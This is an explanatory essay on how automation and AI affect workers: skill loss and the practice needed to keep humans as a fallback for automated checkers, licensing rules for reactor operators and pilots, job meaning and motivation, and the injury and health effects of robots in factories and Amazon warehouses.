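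A minority of residents became competent anyway, in ways their training programmes did not officially approve. They concentrated on robotic surgery early, which left less time for general training. They rehearsed on simulators and with recordings of operations when they were supposed to be learning in the operating room. And they looked for chances to operate near the limit of their ability with little supervision. Beane calls this "shadow learning". A determined trainee can make up for lost practice this way, but the trainee gets a narrower education and some patients get less oversight from experts.

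Beane's figure of 10 to 20 times comes from fieldwork that mainly covered urology and only one make of robot, as he explains in an article for Robohub. Other researchers describe similar difficulties. Green, Mahuron and colleagues interviewed 24 robotic surgeons in 2017 and found that the senior ones had mastered surgical technique before they learned to use the robot, whereas residents had to learn both at once. *Is Robotic Surgery Highlighting Critical Gaps in Resident Training?* (2018) adds that the console physically separates the teacher from the trainee. This evidence is several years old, and hospitals may have changed their training since.

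Something similar could happen if a senior programmer gives an AI agent the small, safe tasks that used to go to a junior colleague. Teaching the junior to use AI thoughtfully would not help much, because they would no longer get those tasks.

### From an hour online to years at work

Unlike most of the workplace studies, the short experiments assign the AI at random, so a difference between groups that is too large to be luck must come from the AI or from the way the researchers provided it. The experiments show that AI help can leave capable adults worse at a task minutes later, depending on the design of the tool and the test.

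These experiments can't show whether the difference lasts, because each tested people in the same session and none tested them again the next day. A developer who learns little about Trio in the first hour may catch up the first time a program fails at work. Or small gaps may add up, because later tasks build on earlier ones.

The participants also had less reason to learn than most employees do. Shen and Tamkin paid them a flat fee and told them to work as fast as possible on a library they might never use again. A new employee expects to need the skill, but may also have a deadline that makes a finished answer more attractive. Many programmers now use coding agents instead of chat assistants. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to harm learning more because the user doesn't even have to think of a question, which is plausible, but they did not test it.

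*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. It looks for a pattern in their practice records that may indicate AI use. Among most users, a stronger pattern went with slower growth in skill, but this was not the case among those who had qualified for two major competitions, the International Olympiad in Informatics and the International Collegiate Programming Contest. Among users who joined after AI tools became common and reached the collegiate contest, a larger shift towards the pattern went with better results without AI.

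The study's explanation is that qualifying filters out people who use AI instead of practicing, leaving those who use it alongside practice. The data are observational, so a loss of interest in the hobby could also cause both heavier AI use and slower progress. But if the study's explanation is right, two trainees can hand in equally good work while only one of them is learning the job. An employer would have to test them without the AI to find out which.

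## How much practice keeps a person able to take over

An employer who tests staff without the machine finds out how good they are today. To count on them as a fallback, the employer also has to know how fast the skill fades and how long it takes to rebuild. Gan and Gan, whose 2026 paper concerns people who check work alongside an automated checker, treat such skill as a stock that drains and refills:

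skill next period = q × skill now + newly effective practice and training

Here q is the share of the skill that survives one period. The words "newly effective" matter because training takes time to help, so a course that a firm starts on the day its checker fails won't improve anyone's skill that day.

Suppose the staff need a skill level of 1 to catch enough errors by themselves, lose 10% of their skill each period, and get no benefit from new training until four periods after it starts. When the checker fails, they have to get through that period and the next three with the skill they already have.

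| Skill when the checker fails | After 1 period | After 2 periods | After 3 periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.000 | 0.900 | 0.810 | 0.729 |
| 1.372 | 1.235 | 1.111 | 1.000 |

A team that just meets the standard on the first day falls below it in the next period. To stay at or above 1 throughout, a team has to start at 1/0.9³ = 1.372, a reserve of 37%. The reserve would be 17% if the staff lost 5% per period and 95% if they lost 20%.

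An employer can keep a smaller reserve if trainees are already due to finish a course, if the checker is running again sooner, or if checking by hand during the interruption restores the skill quickly. It may need no reserve if it can safely postpone the work until the checker is back in service.

### Why a better checker can leave people with less skill

In Gan and Gan's model, an organisation knows that skill fades and chooses how much practice and training to pay for. It weighs the cost of practice against the harm from uncaught errors. The people and the checker each contribute evidence, and their contributions sum to the square of d′, signal detection theory's measure of sensitivity. The share of good work that the organisation wrongly stops is fixed at 5%.

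Human skill adds little to detection once detection is very high. With the weakest of three checkers running, the model's formula implies that one unit of human skill raises the share of errors caught from 47% to 59%. With the best checker running, the same unit raises it from 99.1% to 99.4%. When the checker is out of action, the unit raises the share from 13% to 30%, whichever checker the organisation normally uses. A better checker therefore removes nearly all of the everyday value of skill but leaves its value in an emergency unchanged. Because the organisation has to pay for practice in ordinary times, it provides less of it.

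The table gives the results after the checker has worked without interruption for a long time.

| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors caught while it works | Errors caught when it first fails | Five periods later | Ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.1% | 77.8% |
| Middle | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 69.7% | 74.6% |
| Best | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 62.6% | 71.5% |

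At first, people in the organisation with the best checker would catch only about 13% of the errors, because they have no specific training. The organisation starts retraining them at once, and most of the gap closes within ten periods.

This organisation has good reason to use the best checker, since it bears all the harm from missed errors and in the long run misses 8.8% of them, compared with 15.0% for the organisation with the weakest checker. Its misses are concentrated in the interruptions, when it misses 41.3% of errors and the other organisation misses 23.0%. Where a cluster of missed errors does no more damage than the same number spread over years, the best checker is the right choice despite the lost skill. At a power plant or a hospital, a cluster may do more damage.

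A minimum standard requiring the organisation to be able to catch at least half of all errors whenever the checker failed would raise its costs by about 15% with the best checker and not at all with the other two. The organisation could also have staff stop work on weaker evidence during an interruption. If the staff with the best checker wrongly stopped 20% of good work instead of 5%, they would catch 50.6% of errors on the first day instead of 21.5%, with no extra training. An organisation that bears only part of the harm has less reason to take either step. With the middle checker, an organisation that bears 30% of the harm keeps so little skill that it catches 23% of errors when the checker fails, instead of 50%.

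All these figures come from a model whose inputs Gan and Gan chose for illustration, not from workplace measurements. The model assumes that staff lose 15% of their skill per period but doesn't define the length of a period, so it can't show how many hours a real checker should practise. It also assumes that the automated checker is out of action a fifth of the time, which is a lot. If failures were rarer, the organisation would have even less reason to maintain the skill.

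The link between a better checker and less human skill depends on people adding evidence of their own while the checker works. If experts get more out of a good tool than novices do, a better tool could make expertise more valuable. The link can also fail when the checker is weak and the organisation tolerates very few false alarms. In the model, errors are equally common whether or not the checker is working, but a software change could both disable a checker and introduce new faults. The model also treats staff as knowing when the checker has failed, but the hospitals that used a poor sepsis model did not recognise how many cases it missed.

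### When trained workers can leave

Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026), in *Managing the Human Fallback*, model a firm whose AI does a task better than the worker whenever it functions. Keeping the worker involved therefore lowers output now, and a firm whose workers can't leave does so only because the AI may fail later. Such a firm has reason to train people less if a future AI will fail less often, but not if it will only produce better work, because workers' skill matters only when the AI is down. Gan and Gan reach a different result about quality because the people in their model are useful even while the checker works.

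Reliability also makes the skill harder to keep. The workers in this model learn by working alongside the AI and by covering for it when it fails, and they lose skill when it does the work for them. To keep a worker's skill level, the firm has to route this share of the work through the worker:

γ / (φπ + γ)

where γ is the rate at which unused skill erodes, φ is the rate of learning and π is the probability that the AI fails. With rates from one of the paper's examples (γ = 0.3 and φ = 0.5), the share is 55% if the AI fails half the time and 92% if it fails 5% of the time. The firm thus has the least reason to keep people involved when doing so takes the most work, much as Bainbridge argued about training. The formula leaves out one obvious remedy, however. A firm that schedules practice without the AI does not have to wait for a failure.

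Singh and colleagues then add a second, identical firm. Both firms pay the same market wage, and after the first period the workers choose between them again and take their skills with them. A firm that kept its workers in practice has paid the whole cost but can expect to employ only half of them later. When workers care little about what a job teaches them, each firm usually invests less in keeping them in practice than it would without a rival, and never more. The economist Gary Becker made a similar argument about general training in 1962. In one numerical example, one firm keeps its workers fully involved and the other doesn't involve them at all. The firm that doesn't involve its workers earns more per worker (7.732 against 7.465) because it later employs people the other firm trained.

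That example shows that free-riding can pay, but not that it is common. The AI in it fails 72% of the time in the first period and 48% in the second, so it does not represent the dependable machines that make people lose practice. Competition can also lead a firm to offer practice in order to attract workers, if they strongly prefer jobs that build skill. In the model, the firm offers the most practice to workers who are already nearly as good as the AI, and they may not be the ones who most need it to serve as a fallback.

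The model is still a reason for common rules, because an employer that pays for practice is at less of a disadvantage if its competitors have to pay for it too.

### Minimum practice for reactor operators and pilots

To keep a licence active, a US nuclear reactor operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts per calendar quarter, according to *§ 55.53 Conditions of licenses* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. Before returning to duty, an operator who falls short must work 40 hours under the direction of a licensed operator, including a complete tour of the plant and the handovers between shifts.

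Under eCFR's *Part 55—Operators' Licenses*, a shift counts only if the operator works in a position that requires a licence and is responsible for its duties. But an uneventful shift counts as much as one with a serious fault. On a literal reading, an operator could also work the required shifts in the first week of January and then none until the last week of June, more than five months later.

Besides meeting the shift minimum, operators go through back-to-back requalification programmes of up to two years each, with written examinations and a yearly operating test. The regulation lists 27 control tasks and abnormal events for them to practise where they apply to the plant. Operators practise twelve of these every year, including start-up, loss of coolant and loss of electrical power, and the rest, including a malfunction of an automatic control system, on a two-year cycle. The list does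 not bind every plant, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can instead approve a programme that a plant has built from its own analysis of the job.

A reactor operator's licence is valid only for the facility named on it, so another plant can't hire the operator and put them at the controls the next day. This should weaken plants' incentive to leave training to others.

These requirements may change, because the NRC (2026) announced in February that it was revising the rules for operators' licences. As of 1 September, the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) listed expected dates of 14 September 2026 for the proposed rule and 31 March 2027 for the final rule.

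Under eCFR's *§ 121.439 Pilot qualification*, an airline pilot must have made three take-offs and landings in the aircraft type within the past 90 days. A pilot who misses the deadline must make three more under a check pilot's supervision, including a take-off with a simulated failure of the most critical engine and an instrument landing at the lowest limits the airline may use.

The airline rule sets no minimum for flying by hand. The stricter rule for smaller commercial operators, eCFR's *§ 135.247 Pilot qualifications*, requires a captain carrying passengers to have made the three take-offs and landings as "the sole manipulator of the flight controls".

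For the rest of an airline flight, the FAA has relied on advice. In January 2013 it encouraged airlines to include manual flying in both training and regular service, according to Gan and Gan. It cited an increase in handling errors and warned that continuous use of automation does not reinforce manual skills. A working group of government and industry representatives made a similar recommendation later that year. In 2016 the Department of Transportation's Inspector General found that the FAA had no process for ensuring that pilots kept up their manual flying and had limited means of finding out how often they did it.

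Recent practice seems to matter. Gan and Gan cite a study by Haslbeck and Hoermann of 126 randomly selected airline pilots, in which recent flying predicted performance on a manual approach better than total experience or time since flight school did. The study did not assign pilots to different amounts of practice, so other differences between the pilots could explain part of the result. The result supports counting recent flights instead of career hours, but it does not show that three landings in 90 days are enough.

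The 90-day rule may also protect the wrong skill. If pilots' ability to diagnose failures fades faster than their manual skill, as research by Casner and colleagues indicates, a few routine landings will do little to preserve their diagnostic ability. The reactor rules protect it better because their annual test covers abnormal and emergency situations as well as routine control.

Gan and Gan would have employers first decide what share of errors their staff must catch unaided, then test them on cases with known answers, and repeat the test later to estimate how fast they lose the skill. An employer could then set a minimum amount of practice, as the reactor rules do, but base it on that target instead of on hours. This approach is sensible but demanding, because it needs large tests. A test with 100 faulty and 100 sound cases can distinguish people who catch half the errors from people who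 catch 90%, but it is too small to detect the loss of skill over a single period in the model. A fixed number of shifts is a crude substitute, but an inspector can check it from a roster.

### What a simulator can replace

The reactor rules require an operator to work the quarterly shifts in the real plant but allow practice on a simulator for emergencies, such as a loss of coolant, that would be too dangerous to stage in the plant. The simulator must respond to the operator's actions as the real plant would, and the plant's owner must keep testing it and correct any discrepancies. When licence applicants use it for their required control tasks, it must also model the reactor's most recent load of fuel.

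Airline pilots can do all three required take-offs and landings in an approved simulator. Relief pilots on international flights have always done this routinely, and many domestic pilots did so during the pandemic, according to Flying's *Do airline crews have the same recency requirements as GA pilots?*. To keep the exercise realistic, the regulation requires a qualified person in every required crew seat and bars the instructor from saving time by moving the simulated aircraft straight back to the start of the approach.

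Simulation can teach a well-defined skill better than live work. Gan and Gan cite a 2011 review of medical training in which simulation with deliberate practice gave better results for specific skills than traditional clinical education. In a simulator, a trainee can repeat the difficult part many times instead of waiting for the right patient on a ward. But the review compared ways of teaching a skill and did not test whether occasional sessions keep experienced people ready through years of automated work. A set of exercises also may not include the range of cases that routine work brings.

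Simulators are also a poor test of attention. Pilots in a training session expect something to go wrong, whereas an operator at work may have to notice a fault after months without one. A good session can show that someone knows how to recover from a stall, but not that they would recognise one at night after hours on autopilot. Simulator training also doesn't give an operator up-to-date knowledge of the real plant, which is presumably why the 40 hours of supervised work include a tour and the shift handovers.

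Organisations without a simulator can plant errors for staff to find instead. A software company could give its reviewers code with known faults and switch off their automated checker for the exercise. The reviewers would get practice and the company would learn what share of the faults they catch, but only for the kinds of fault it had thought to plant.

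## How automation changes motivation and job satisfaction

Employers provide manual practice so that staff can take over from the machine, but operators may want it for their own reasons. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant whose operators would go back to manual control at night unless a manager was there. She does not report why, but they may have been bored, wanted practice or distrusted the controls. She argues that skill matters to the person who has it, because skilled operators know they can take over if they have to. Without that skill, the job is "very boring but very responsible", and operators have no chance to acquire the abilities they need to handle the responsibility.

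Skill also gives people status, at work and outside it. Bainbridge observes that operators whose job has shrunk to monitoring may insist on high pay as the last symbol of a status the job no longer justifies. Hu and Hirsh, cited by Nikolova, Cnossen and Nikolaev in *Robots, Meaning, and Self-Determination* (2023), found that people would accept 37% less pay for a meaningful job than for a meaningless one. Operators who insist on high pay may therefore be reasonably asking for compensation for the meaning their job has lost.

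### Scoring a job

The psychologists Richard Hackman and Greg Oldham developed the job characteristics model in the 1970s to explain why some jobs motivate people more than others. Workers rate five features of their job from 1 to 7:

- Skill variety: how many different skills the work uses.
- Task identity: how far the worker completes a whole, recognisable piece of work.
- Task significance: how much the work matters to other people.
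- Autonomy: how much freedom the worker has to decide how and when to do it.
- Feedback: how clearly the work shows the worker how well it is going.

The ratings combine into a single score, which can run from 1 to 343:

score = (variety + identity + significance) / 3 × autonomy × feedback

The table applies this to an invented control room operator whose plant automates a process he used to run by hand. The last two rows show what would happen if the employer then restored one feature to its old level.

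| | Variety | Identity | Significance | Autonomy | Feedback | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running the process by hand | 5 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 160 |
| After automation | 3 | 3 | 6 | 2 | 3 | 24 |
| After automation, autonomy restored | 3 | 3 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 60 |
| After automation, variety restored | 5 | 3 | 6 | 2 | 3 | 28 |

The plant's product matters as much as before, so significance stays at 6, but the score falls by 85%. The formula multiplies by autonomy and feedback, so a job that lacks either gets a low score no matter how varied or important it is. For the same reason, restoring autonomy helps this operator far more than restoring variety.

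Meta-analyses have generally found that adding up the five ratings predicts satisfaction and motivation at least as well as the multiplied score. The operator's total falls from 27 to 17, a drop of 37%, which is much smaller than the drop in his multiplied score. Neither percentage measures how much motivation he has lost, because a rating scale that starts at 1 has no true zero. The five features are still a useful list of what automation can change, but the exact score deserves little weight.

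The psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan developed self-determination theory, which starts from people's needs instead of the features of a job. It holds that people need competence, autonomy and relatedness (connection with others and a sense of being appreciated). At work, people feel competent when a task matches their skill. If it is too easy, they feel that anyone could have done it, so a machine that takes over the hard part can make a job less satisfying as well as less tiring. Relatedness has no direct counterpart among the five job features, but automation can affect it by changing how often colleagues meet or need each other's help. In *GenAI and the psychology of work*, Hermann, Puntoni and Morewedge apply the theory to generative AI and conclude that it can benefit workers psychologically but can also frustrate all three needs.

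### Robots in European industry

Nikolova, Cnossen and Nikolaev looked for such effects across whole industries. They combined surveys of workers in 20 European countries and 14 industries, from 2010, 2015 and 2021, with figures for industrial robots per 10,000 workers. The robots mainly do routine manual work such as welding, painting, packing and moving materials. To separate the effect of robots from other influences, they used instrumental variables, a statistical technique that relies on changes in robot use originating outside the workplaces studied.

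They estimate that doubling robot use in an industry lowers workers' ratings of how meaningful their work is by 0.9% and of their autonomy by 1%. These effects are small, but robot use rose by an average of 389% between 2005 and 2020. If the food and drink industry increased its robot use 7.5-fold to match the car industry, they would expect meaningfulness to fall by 6.8% and autonomy by 7.5%, assuming the harm grows in proportion to the number of robots.

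Only workers with repetitive tasks lost autonomy, and the loss was larger for people with less education or lower-skilled jobs. Working with a computer fully offset this loss; the researchers treat computer work as a sign that the person controls the machine. Meaningfulness declined more widely, mostly regardless of people's tasks, skills, age or sex. Competence and relatedness also tended to fall, but those results were less consistent.

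The robot figures cover whole industries, so some of the workers surveyed may never have been near a robot. The average effects are small, but the effect on people who work beside robots could be large. A survey of current workers also leaves out anyone who quit or lost their job because of the robots.

It is not clear whether people dislike the automated work itself or fear that a machine will replace them. Nikolova and colleagues describe a Norwegian study by Schwabe and Castellacci in which robots increased workers' fear of replacement, which lowered their job satisfaction. But Gorny and Woodard found that among workers in the United States and Europe, monotony and a lack of meaning explained the low satisfaction in automatable jobs better than fear of replacement did. In Germany, Gihleb and colleagues found that robots had no effect on job satisfaction.

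### Returning to work without AI

Office workers often use AI for one task and do the next by themselves. Wu and colleagues (2025) studied this switch in four experiments with more than 3,500 people. Participants did tasks such as writing a Facebook post, an email or a subordinate's performance review. Some used ChatGPT for the first task and worked alone on the second (Fortune, 2025).

Researchers report in the American Association for Physician Leadership's *Research* that people wrote longer, more analytical reviews and warmer emails with AI. But when they then worked without it, their intrinsic motivation (interest in a task for its own sake) dropped by an average of 11% and their boredom rose by 20%. Motivation and boredom stayed about the same among people who never used AI.

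Participants felt less in control while using AI, but their motivation fell when they worked alone and felt in control again, so loss of autonomy can't easily explain the drop. The researchers suggest that AI removes the most demanding and stimulating parts of a task, and that people notice the contrast when they return to solo work. Liu and colleagues gave a similar explanation for why people gave up on fraction problems after losing their assistant. Working alone may have felt slow after working with AI.

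The researchers warn that lower motivation could eventually lead to dissatisfaction and burnout, but a change in mood between two tasks is weak evidence for that. They advise managers to schedule demanding solo work early in the day and AI-assisted work later. That makes sense if the contrast between the two kinds of work is the problem, since people would then switch from AI-assisted to solo work less often.

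How people use the AI also seems to matter. In an experiment by Lee, Yin and colleagues, summarised in beSpacific's *Passive AI use at work increases feelings of work meaninglessness*, 269 people did writing tasks typical of their occupations. Some wrote without AI, some copied the AI's output, and some wrote a draft and then used AI to refine it. HR Dive reports that people who copied felt 20% less ownership of the result than people who wrote without AI. They also felt 10% less confident in their own ability and found the work 10% less meaningful, and both measures stayed lower when they went back to writing unaided. Those who drafted first largely avoided these losses.

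However, the people who copied also enjoyed the task more and were more satisfied with the outcome, so an employer who asked only whether staff liked using the tool would have missed the loss of meaning. Yin told Penn State that employees who rely passively on AI will feel "very alienated from their work" in the long term. A few writing tasks can't confirm that prediction, but they give employers a reason to ask about more than enjoyment.

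In *Beyond Performance*, a study of 408 participants, Lopez-Rodriguez, Alakbarli and colleagues (2026) also found that AI use reduced meaning and ownership. The effect was weaker for people who were already satisfied with their jobs.

### Inspecting circuit boards after a robot

Low motivation can also affect how well people check a machine's work. People sometimes make less effort in a team than they would alone, which psychologists call social loafing. It is more likely when nobody can tell who contributed what, when a partner performs well, or when one person's work duplicates another's. All three conditions can apply to an inspector who checks products after a reliable machine.

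In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) tested this on 42 students, who searched 320 images of circuit boards for scratches, cracked capacitors and soldering faults. The images were blurred, and participants moved a small window over them to bring each part into focus. Half of the students worked alone. The others believed that a robot arm had already inspected the boards, and saw red marks wherever it had supposedly found a defect. The inspection was staged. The marks were correct for the first 240 images, but five defects in the last 80 had no mark.

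Students who worked alone found an average of 4.2 of those five defects, while students who followed the robot found 3.3. The evidence for a difference is modest, because the reported p-value of 0.029 appears to come from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.06.

The students who followed the robot seemed to work as hard as the other group. Both groups uncovered about 90% of each image and took about the same time, roughly 19 seconds per image at first and 11 by the end. They also rated their effort and how responsible they felt similarly. Cymek and colleagues suggest that the group with the robot kept moving the window but paid less attention to what it revealed.

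Motivation may explain this result, but so may the rarity of the defects. The students working alone had been finding defects throughout, whereas those working with the robot had gone through 240 images without finding any that it had missed. They had good reason to expect none, and people often overlook things they rarely see. To separate the two explanations, researchers could have a third group work alone on boards with equally rare defects. If that group also missed more of them, the robot partner would not be the cause.

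Experiments with human partners give more direct evidence of reduced effort. Cymek and Manzey (2022) had people double-check the quality of chemical products after a colleague who made almost no mistakes. Over time they checked less often and missed more defects than people working alone. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* describes earlier research in which people did not reduce their effort when checking after a moderately reliable partner, and sometimes worked harder after a poor one. If people treat robots the same way, they will check a better robot's work less carefully. But when Onnasch and Panayotidis had people fill gift bags alone or with a robot, the robot made no difference to how many bags they filled or how many mistakes they made.

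### Writers who see AI as a rival

People whose work is part of their identity may see a machine that can do it as a competitor. For *Investigating Writing Professionals' Relationships with Generative AI*, Varanasi, Nov and Wiesenfeld (2026) surveyed 403 professional writers in the United States, from poets to technical writers. They measured separately how strongly each person saw AI as a rival and how strongly as a collaborator. The largest group, 146 people, scored high on both.

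Writers who saw AI more as a collaborator reported higher productivity and job satisfaction. Those who saw it more as a rival put more effort into developing their skills, but were neither more nor less satisfied. Writers who saw AI as a collaborator but not a rival rated their satisfaction about 0.4 points higher on a seven-point scale than those who saw it as neither. Those who saw it as both reported the most effort to maintain their skills.

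Varanasi and colleagues asked writers how much effort they put into their skills, not how good those skills were, and collaboration was not associated with less effort overall. Their data therefore do not show the long-term skill deterioration that they also attribute to collaboration. A survey taken at one time cannot show whether a collaborative attitude makes people satisfied, because those who already like their jobs may be more willing to see a new tool as a partner. Attitudes to AI, age, sex and education together account for less than 5% of the variation in satisfaction.

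The writers' comments suggest that it matters who decides what the AI does. A copywriter whose agency required AI felt that it took some of the "spark" out of the work, and so put less energy into it. A technical writer who used AI for proofreading and consistency checks was glad to have more time for higher-value work. On average, writers used AI least for tasks in which they considered themselves experts, and more for tasks that were repetitive, non-essential or difficult for them. When they had a choice, they seem to have kept much of the work that is central to their professional identity.

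Some specialists may leave instead. According to *Scientists and engineers leaving jobs that AI has changed "beyond recognition"*, a press release by the recruitment company SThree, 16% of respondents had seen colleagues leave after AI changed their work, and 45% said that their organisation had struggled to replace specialists who left. Hale reported the figures for the news site TechRadar in *A growing number of scientists, engineers and tech workers have seen colleagues leave* (October 2026).

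The 16% figure doesn't measure how many scientists and engineers have quit over AI, because many people can notice the same departure, and they may be wrong about the reason for it. One figure from one survey also can't support the claim in Hale's headline that the number is growing. SThree makes money by finding specialists for employers, so it has an interest in drawing attention to departures that leave hard-to-fill vacancies. The survey is still a reason to ask people who resign whether AI affected their decision.

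### Drudgery and the division of tasks

Many people are glad to hand over part of their job. Robots have taken on dangerous and dirty work such as bomb disposal and sewer cleaning, and AI can relieve office staff of repetitive paperwork. In a survey of 11,749 workers by the consulting firm BCG (2026), 67% of regular users said AI had improved their job satisfaction. People who dislike the tools are less likely to become regular users, and BCG sells advice on adopting AI, so the true share may be lower. But the result fits Lee and colleagues' finding that even people who copied the AI's text enjoyed the task more.

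Whether people benefit from automation depends partly on what they do with the time it saves. At Yokkaichi, the control program spared operators from adjusting valves, but it also removed a task that kept them in direct control of the process. Smids, Nyholm and Berkers, in *Robots in the Workplace*, describe robots as both a threat to meaningful work and an opportunity for it. Work design researchers argue that the effect depends mainly on how an employer divides tasks between people and machines.

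Barrett and colleagues (2012), in a case study described by Nikolova, Cnossen and Nikolaev, found that a drug-dispensing robot in a hospital pharmacy affected three groups of staff differently. Pharmacists got medicines faster and had more time to advise patients, which made their work more interesting and sociable. Their assistants had previously used their knowledge of where each medicine belonged. Now they loaded the robot, which guided where each item went, and they felt less competent and less independent. Technicians had done much the same work as the assistants, but they became responsible for fixing the robot, which often stalled, and they felt more competent and higher in status.

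Some assistants knew how to fix the robot's faults, but only technicians had permission to do so. The hospital could have given assistants some of that work without changing the machine, so it was not inevitable that technicians would gain and assistants would lose. Lee and colleagues' experiment gives stronger evidence for the same view. In it, people who drafted first kept a sense of meaning that people who copied lost.

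Dividing tasks well may not prevent every loss. In the European data, meaningfulness fell even among people whose tasks protected their autonomy, although the survey's questions about tasks were fairly crude. In *When AI Does the Work*, Nikolova, Milanova and Wang (2026) tested whether simply attributing work to AI changes how people feel about a task. Participants judged the same slogans more harshly when they believed AI had made them. According to Brookings, the label also made the task feel slightly less meaningful and had a larger effect on effort. The task was short, and nobody in the experiment worked directly with an AI system. Still, some employees may put less effort into a job once they know a machine did the previous step, even if their own part has not changed.

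## What automated work does to operators' health

Automation can affect operators' health by changing how physically hard and mentally tiring their work is, and how much control they have over it. A robot that carries heavy loads may protect an operator's back, but it may also leave the operator repeating one movement all day at a pace they can't choose. Evidence on injuries comes mostly from records that employers have to keep, and evidence on strain comes mainly from asking people how they feel.

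### Industrial robots and injuries

Gihleb, Giuntella and colleagues (2022), in *Industrial Robots, Workers’ Safety, and Health*, studied injuries at US workplaces from 2005 to 2011, mostly in high-hazard industries. The injury records did not show which workplaces had robots, so the researchers estimated each local area's exposure to robots from its mix of industries and the number of robots each industry used nationally. They then tested whether injury rates fell more where exposure grew more.

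The researchers used instrumental variables, as in the European study of robots and meaningful work. They counted only the growth in US robots that they could predict from robot growth in the same industries in nine European countries. They also checked that, between 1996 and 2001, injuries had not already been falling faster in the areas that later gained more robots.

An increase of 1.34 robots per 1,000 workers (one standard deviation) lowered the injury rate by 16%. Robot numbers grew by about a quarter of that amount during the study. The researchers report three overlapping injury rates, and subtracting one from another gives the effect by severity.

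| Result of the injury | Average cases per 100 full-time workers a year | Change with 1.34 more robots per 1,000 workers |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment, but no days off or restricted work | 2.9 | −0.3 |
| Restricted work or a transfer, but no days off | 2.0 | −1.0 |
| Days off work | 2.2 | +0.1 |
| All recorded injuries | 7.1 | −1.2 |

The small increase in injuries that led to days off work could easily be due to chance. The drop in the overall rate therefore came from milder injuries, although the researchers cite a warning that employers may report days off inaccurately. The lower rate also doesn't prove that any individual's work became safer. If robots replaced people in the most dangerous jobs, the average rate would fall even if nothing changed for the remaining workers.

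Deaths may have increased. In *Automation and Diverging Health Risks*, Ang, Kim and colleagues (2025) used a similar method to compare 33 US states. They estimate that between 1996 and 2010 robots prevented about 33,000 non-fatal injuries a year but added 42 deaths a year. They suggest that robots may be causing some of these deaths directly, but they also cite a search of US records that found only 41 robot-related deaths between 1992 and 2017, fewer than two a year. Most of the extra deaths must therefore have another cause, which could be an indirect effect of automation or some other difference between the states.

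Mental health also got worse in the US areas with more robots. With the same increase of 1.34 robots per 1,000 workers, residents reported about half a day more of poor mental health per month, compared with an average of 3.7 days. Deaths from drugs and alcohol rose by about 10%, but suicides did not change significantly. The drug and alcohol result needs particular caution because Gihleb and colleagues report an average of 391 such deaths per 100,000 people, roughly half the US death rate from all causes.

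These figures cover everyone in an area, including people who lost their jobs and people who never worked near a robot. Gihleb and colleagues attribute the harm to pressure on the job market and the fear it creates. That explanation is plausible, but we can learn little from it about the health of people who work with robots every day.

The German data cover 6,228 individual workers between 1994 and 2016. The analysis compares each person's answers over time as robots spread through the industry where that person worked in 1994. Using the 1994 industry prevents later moves into or out of automated industries from distorting the comparison. A one-standard-deviation increase in robots lowered the chance of reporting a doctor-assessed disability by 5% and the chance of having a very physically demanding job by 4%.

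Gihleb and colleagues found no significant effect on German workers' mental health, but this was a weak test. They used people's ratings of their satisfaction with work and life, and a score for how mentally demanding each occupation is. The occupation score would not change if a job became more stressful but kept the same title. They also cite a study by Abeliansky and Beulmann that used similar German data and found that mental health declined as exposure to robots increased.

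### Warehouse robots

A factory robot may take over a whole task, but the robots in many Amazon warehouses leave pickers to do the reaching and grasping. *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory* (Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran, 2025) examined injury records from 141 Amazon warehouses between 2016 and 2020. Warehouses with robots had 40% fewer severe injuries (those that made people miss work) but 77% more non-severe injuries, such as sprains, strains and repetitive-motion problems that often move someone to lighter duties.

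The effect on the total depends on how common each kind was to begin with. Suppose a warehouse without robots has four severe and six non-severe injuries per 100 workers. Applying the two percentages gives

4 × 0.60 + 6 × 1.77 = 2.4 + 10.6 = 13.0

so the total rises by 30% even though severe injuries fall. It would rise in any warehouse where non-severe injuries made up more than about a third of the original total.

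This helps to explain why news reports about the same company seem to disagree with the study. Engadget reports that an investigation by the news organisation Reveal found serious injuries were 50% more common at Amazon's robotic warehouses from 2016 to 2019. But Reveal's *What are injury rates like at Amazon warehouses?* (2020) counts an injury as serious if it leads to time off or job restrictions. Injuries that lead to job restrictions include many that Burtch and colleagues call non-severe.

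Amazon says that recordable injuries and lost-time injuries were both less common at its robotic sites in 2022. The lost-time figure agrees with the study, but the figure for all recordable injuries probably does not. Conditions may have improved since 2020, but outsiders can't tell because, according to GeekWire, Amazon did not disclose how many sites it compared or publish the same comparison for earlier years.

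Amazon chose which warehouses got robots, so the robotic warehouses may have differed from the others in ways that affect injuries. Burtch and colleagues therefore also looked at busy periods such as Prime Day and Black Friday. During these periods, sprains and strains rose more at robotic warehouses than at the others, relative to cuts, fractures and bruises. A permanent difference between the warehouses would not explain why the gap widened when work sped up.

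Workers' accounts also suggest that pace matters. George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn’t made workers safer* (2025) reports an analysis of thousands of online posts by Amazon warehouse workers. People at robotic sites described the work as "not physically exhausting", but some said they had to pick two to three times as many items. Some also reported burnout or "zoning out". People who post about their jobs may not be typical.

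An invented example shows how this could happen. A picker who walks between shelves picks 100 items an hour, or 1,000 in a ten-hour shift. When robots bring the shelves, the target rises to 250 an hour, or 2,500 a shift. Even if better shelf heights cut the strain of each reach by 30%, the total strain on the shoulder is 75% higher. The shoulder also loses the rest it got while the picker walked. But the picker has fewer chances to fall or be hurt by a heavy load, so severe injuries can become less common.

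Some of the apparent change could come from how employers handle injuries. A sprained wrist counts as severe if the warehouse sends the worker home, but not if it finds them light work. A robotic site with more light work available would then seem to have fewer severe injuries. In the example with ten injuries, though, this could account for at most 1.6 of the 4.6 extra non-severe cases.

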